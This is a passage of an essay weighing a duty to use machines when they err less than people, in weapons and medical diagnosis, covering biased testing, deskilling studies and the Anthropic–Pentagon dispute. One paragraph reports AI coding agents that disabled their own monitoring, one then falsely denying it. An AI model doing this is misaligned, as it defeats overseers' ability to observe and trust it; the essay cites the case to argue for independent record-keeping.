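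The effect of moral uncertainty is clearer when the army has a third option. Suppose soldiers have to confirm each target that the machine picks. They prevent 2 of its 6 wrongful deaths, but their delays let through attackers who kill 3 people. The total is 7 deaths, 1 more than with the machine alone, and no machine decides to kill anyone. Human confirmation is then better than full autonomy if *w* is above 0.005, a quarter of the threshold for sending soldiers alone. A minister who can't decide whether machine killing is wrong therefore has a much better reason to require confirmation than to give up the machine.

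## Whether institutions can be trusted to apply the duty

Someone can accept the argument for using the more accurate decider and still not want armies and hospitals to adopt the duty as a rule. The duty applies only when a machine makes fewer serious mistakes than people do, so somebody has to decide whether it does. That will usually be the organisation that wants to use the machine, relying on figures from the company that sells it. Both may have reasons unrelated to saving lives for saying that the machine is more accurate.

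### Who tests the machine and who gains

Riesen writes on the Blog of the APA that weapons makers must build systems that reliably follow the laws of war, and must themselves run the tests that provide evidence of this. He also holds a company's staff partly responsible for its weapons' mistakes. This gives the company a reason to build a good weapon, but also a reason not to look too hard for faults, because a fatal fault is harder to excuse if its own engineers had recorded it.

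A duty to use the more accurate decider gives companies a stronger incentive to publish only favourable trials, because a good result would then oblige every hospital that can afford the program to buy it, rather than just helping the company sell it. Suppose a program is exactly as accurate as radiologists, so that by chance it comes out ahead in about half of all trials. A company that runs four trials has a 94% chance of getting at least one favourable result, and if it publishes just the favourable ones, hospitals will see only evidence that the program is better. Requiring companies to register every trial before it starts would help, because readers could then ask about the unpublished ones.

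The buyers have interests too. Sparrow and Hatherley point out that demand for healthcare is almost unlimited, so a hospital may use the time a program saves to treat more patients rather than to give each patient longer with a doctor. Managers can count patients more easily than they can measure care. A hospital that expects to save money this way has a reason to accept the maker's figures without asking many questions.

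Sparrow wants to ban autonomous weapons but accepts the duty in medicine. He and Hatherley write that "it will be obligatory to defer to the machines" whenever this gives patients better outcomes. They also note that if using anything but the best program harms patients, every hospital must use the same one. The program with the most users also collects the most data, which helps it stay ahead. Its maker could then demand exorbitant prices from hospitals and patients, and one fault could affect hundreds of thousands of people.

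Keeping a second program as a backup is expensive, because a hospital has to connect each one to its records and often change how its staff work. But using the backup for some patients might add few missed diagnoses. Suppose doctors miss 10 cancers per 1,000 patients, program A misses 6 and program B misses 7. If a health service uses B for a tenth of its patients and A for the rest, it misses one more cancer per 10,000 patients than if it used only A. It also has a working alternative if A fails or its maker doubles the price. A duty applied to each patient separately would forbid this arrangement, so any sensible version has to apply to the health service as a whole.

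People who say a machine isn't ready can also have something to gain. Radiologists may lose work if a program is better, and an officer may lose standing. Distrust of interested parties is therefore a reason to have someone else run the tests, but not a reason to favour the human or the machine.

### How fewer errors can lead to more deaths

Even a test conducted honestly can mislead if it measures only the error rate. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes a year and causes one wrongful death for every 10 strikes, or 10 deaths a year. A new weapon halves the rate to one for every 20. Because each strike now seems safer, commanders approve three times as many, and 300 strikes cause 15 wrongful deaths. In general, total deaths rise whenever use increases by a larger factor than the error rate falls. At the checkpoint, where the rate falls from 10 to 6 per 1,000, total errors return to their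 old level once the army makes two-thirds more decisions.

A defender of the weapon could reply that 300 strikes with the old weapon would have caused 30 wrongful deaths, so the new one saved 15 people. That is the right comparison if the army would have carried out 300 strikes anyway. If it carried out the other 200 only because it had the new weapon, the 15 deaths should be compared with the original 10. The extra strikes might still be justified if, for instance, they prevented attacks that would have killed 50 people, but the army would need evidence of this beyond the weapon's lower error rate.

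Using a more accurate program more often isn't always worse, even if the total number of errors rises. If a program halves the rate of needless biopsies from 2% to 1%, and a hospital uses the savings to screen 3,000 women instead of 1,000, needless biopsies rise from 20 to 30. But 2,000 more women have had a scan that might find a cancer early. They could have declined it, whereas people who live near the target of an extra strike are given no choice.

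There is some evidence that precise weapons have led governments to use force more often, but it is weak. According to the Modern War Institute's *How to avoid civilian casualties during drone strikes*, the Bush administration first used drones for targeted killing, the Obama administration expanded the practice and the Trump administration established it more firmly. Good Authority, an American political science website, describes a "moral hazard", meaning that people take greater risks when they don't bear the consequences. It reports that Obama conceded in 2016 that the country was becoming complacent about drones. This fits the worry, but it doesn't show that precision caused the growth in drone use. These presidents were fighting groups in remote places, and without drones they might have used piloted aircraft, sent special forces or done nothing.

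Precision can also make the public less tolerant of attacks that kill civilians, because people expect more of precise weapons, as Walsh (2013) argues in *Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force*. If so, a government that advertised the checkpoint machine's accuracy might face more anger over 6 deaths than it used to face over 10. That would discourage careless use, but only if the public heard about the deaths. The Loop's *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point* argues that autocratic governments can hide or justify civilian harm through state media, and that they use precise weapons to pressure a society rather than protect it. Accuracy does not protect civilians from a government that deliberately targets what they depend on, such as a power station in winter.

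The rules for using a weapon can matter as much as the weapon. *Double Standards* (2021), which concerns American drone strikes in Pakistan, describes a disagreement about the Obama administration's limits on strikes. One commentator credits "many layers of oversight" with reducing the error rate, while a legal expert thinks stricter limits had an effect "only at the margins". The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision* attributes the hundreds of civilian deaths from American drones partly to genuine errors and partly to targeting rules and military cultures that gave more weight to avoiding civilian deaths at some times than at others. A more accurate machine could reduce the errors, but it would still apply lax targeting rules if it were given them.

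### Whether safer wars start more easily

A related fear is that protecting soldiers will lead to more wars. Riesen quotes Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, who wrote in 2017 that "democratically unchecked military operations" would become increasingly likely. The reasoning is that dead and traumatised soldiers are among the main reasons voters oppose a war. If machines do the fighting, fewer voters have a son or daughter at risk, and a government can start a war without persuading them.

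Riesen replies that the objection applies equally to remote-controlled drones, so people who accept Strawser's case for drones can't raise it against autonomous weapons alone. Riesen also argues that it applies to every technology that makes fighting safer. The extent to which safer fighting makes wars easier to start is an empirical question, and Riesen thinks the objection lacks support unless someone shows that autonomous weapons differ from earlier protective technologies in this respect.

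These replies defeat the claim that autonomous weapons raise a completely new problem, but they don't show that the problem is small. A worry can apply to many technologies and be correct about all of them. Autonomous weapons also differ from better helmets, because an army still has to find someone to wear each helmet. Gross cites an estimate that each Predator or Reaper drone requires about 110 people. At that rate, an army with 1,100 trained staff can fly about ten. If autonomy cut the number to 11 people per drone, the same staff could fly 100. If each drone attacked as often as before and made 40% fewer fatal mistakes, the army would cause six times as many wrongful deaths. The army might choose to fly fewer drones, but a shortage of staff would no longer force it to.

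The effect on whether wars start is harder to estimate, but it is easy to calculate how large it would have to be to cancel out the benefit of greater accuracy. Suppose a war would wrongfully kill 10,000 civilians if soldiers fought it and 6,000 if machines did. If machines raise the chance of war over the next decade from 30% to 50%, the expected number of deaths is 3,000 either way. Above 50%, civilians are worse off with the more accurate decider. No one has good figures for this, and some of the additional wars might be justified, such as an intervention to stop a massacre when no government would risk its soldiers.

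Even if the fear is correct, keeping soldiers in danger is a disturbing way to restrain a government. It treats their lives as something the government stands to lose if it starts a bad war. It also leaves civilians facing the less accurate decider when a war does happen. Requiring a vote in parliament before each operation, and a public count of the dead during it, would restrain the government more directly. But governments can't easily hide the deaths of their soldiers, whereas they can evade these requirements, for example by calling a war something else.

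### The skill of the human kept in reserve

Many people who accept machine decisions want a human ready to step in, and institutions may promise one to win support. That promise means little if the human can no longer do the job. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a Polish study in which experienced doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their centres introduced it.

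The four centres switched the AI on or off by date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared how often the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 795 unaided examinations before the AI arrived and 648 afterwards. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The doctors averaged more than 27 years' experience, and each had done over 2,000 colonoscopies.

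Something other than loss of skill may have caused the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free time to see people on their waiting lists. The doctors therefore carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, and may have been more rushed. Detection also fell furthest at the centres that had found the most growths, as one would expect if their earlier figures had been high by luck. The doctors found about as many advanced growths per examination as before. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might have influenced the findings.

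*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss of skill. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

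| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the only clear change was that less experienced doctors found more growths while they had the AI. Some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest loss.

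The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI has gone. That is only partly reassuring for a human kept as a safeguard, because doctors would have to work without the AI as soon as it failed, which is much closer to the Polish situation. Neither study tested whether doctors could still spot the AI's mistakes while using it.

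Regular practice without the machine may not be enough to preserve skill. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI in the second period, and their results still fell. Doctors may also need feedback, so that they find out when they start to miss growths. An army could give checkpoint officers recorded cases to judge without the machine, tell them afterwards which cars had carried bombs, and remove from the reserve anyone whose score had fallen too far.

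Sparrow and Hatherley distinguish a doctor who loses a skill, a doctor who never learns it because machines already do the work, and a profession in which nobody remembers it. The Norwegian trial gives no evidence about the last two, since even its less experienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began. If doctors are no longer taught to work without the machine, hospitals will find it very hard to stop using it, even if someone later shows that it was worse.

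A decline in staff skill can also make a machine look more useful than it is. Before the Polish centres introduced AI, their doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. After it was introduced, the same doctors found them in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it. Comparing the two later rates suggests a clear benefit, but both are lower than the original rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that many trials may have overstated the benefits of AI for this reason. An institution that wants to know whether a machine is better than its staff should therefore measure the staff's performance before installing the machine.

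### What developers say about reliability

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, was in a dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. The department wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons. The seller was thus more cautious than the buyer, although under a duty to use more accurate machines one would normally expect sellers to exaggerate and buyers to be sceptical.

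In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy and wrote that fully autonomous weapons might also prove critical. His objection was that today's most capable general AI models were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

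Before Amodei published the statement, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department didn't want to use AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. But he insisted on access for all lawful purposes and set Anthropic a deadline to agree. After Amodei refused, Emil Michael, a senior department official, accused him of wanting "to personally control" the military, Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported.

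The insult raises a fair question about authority, since citizens can vote out a government that buys bad weapons but not a company's chief executive. But Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and refusing to supply a product isn't commanding anyone. His warning also deserves some weight because it cost Anthropic business. Still, it rests on the supplier's word, since the statement gave no error rates and didn't compare Claude with soldiers. It also concerned the general models of February 2026, so it doesn't show that a specialised weapon such as the Harpy is unreliable.

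The department then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which shut it out of defence contracts, and Anthropic sued. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable for military operations. The dissenting judge thought the law didn't treat a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions as a supply chain risk. In August a judge in a separate case had ruled against the government, finding that it wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The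 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

Amodei used "reliable" to mean that the model makes few serious mistakes, while the court was considering whether the model would do what the army wanted when the army wanted it. A buyer who cares mostly about obedience could choose a machine that kills more innocent people and still truthfully call it more reliable. Other suppliers may also learn from the case to keep quiet about their products' weaknesses, which would leave armies with less of the evidence they need to apply the duty.

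Some failures wouldn't show up in accuracy tests. In October 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described two cases in which AI agents had weakened the company's own monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team while making a repair, because of an earlier instruction not to send messages. Another removed a monitoring tool while moving a program, then falsely told the user that it hadn't. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet. These were coding agents, not weapons, but a checkpoint machine could likewise make excellent decisions about cars and also stop recording them, and a test that counted only wrongful shootings wouldn't detect the missing records.

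### What records can and can't settle

Defenders of using machines can answer that human institutions hide their mistakes too. American officials praised drones for their precision, while *New York Times* investigations revealed considerable harm to civilians, as the Modern War Institute notes. Only 40% of the marines who answered the 2006 survey in Iraq said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. If distrust of institutions counts against relying on machines, it also counts against relying on soldiers whose officers investigate their own units.

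A machine's decision is easier to investigate than a soldier's. A checkpoint machine can store its sensor data, its estimate of the likelihood of an attack, the threshold it applied and its software version. As with a disputed scan, an investigator could rerun that version on the original recording. The investigator could also change one detail, such as replacing a rake with a rifle, to see whether the decision changes. Investigators can't rerun a frightened soldier's decision, and the soldier may honestly misremember what happened.

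But a log records only what the machine detected and did. It can't show whether the dead driver was innocent, so someone still has to search the car and talk to the family. If the army records everyone the machine kills as an attacker, the machine's recorded error rate will be zero. The army also controls who reads the logs, and can classify them. The OpenAI cases suggest having separate equipment keep the record as a further precaution, out of reach of both the machine and the officers who rely on it.

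### Safeguards and the distrust that would remain

Most of the distrust concerns who declares a machine superior, so the most important safeguard is a tester who gains nothing from the result. Medicine already has bodies that could do this, such as NICE. Berz would require its endorsement before doctors had any duty to use a machine. The tester would choose the cases, measure the staff's accuracy before the machine arrived and repeat the comparison after every major update. Hospitals could fund the testing through a levy on all suppliers, so that no company paid for its own test.

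Because a more accurate decider can still cause more harm if it is used more often, the duty should come with a limit on total harm. An army that replaced soldiers who caused 10 wrongful deaths a month could promise to stop and explain itself if the machines caused more than 10 a month, however many decisions they had made. It would have to publish the number of attacks alongside the error rate. This wouldn't stop a justified increase in attacks, but commanders would have to argue for it openly instead of citing a lower error rate.

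These safeguards are realistic for hospitals, where patients and their relatives can sue, and later records often reveal a missed cancer. They are harder to apply in war. An army can't publish exactly what its machine fails to recognise, because attackers would use the information to disguise their bombs. Inspectors with security clearance could see the results in secret, but the people at risk often live in another country and would have to trust inspectors appointed by the army's own government. No state is likely to let a foreign inspector examine its best weapons, and states that can't agree on what human control requires will struggle to agree on a common test.

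The fear of easier wars would also remain, since even an honest test of the machine can't show whether a government should be fighting. A government without independent courts or a free press could announce that its weapons had met the standard, and nobody in the country could safely check. A rule requiring a human decision wouldn't restrain that government much either, because its officers would approve whatever targets it told them to.
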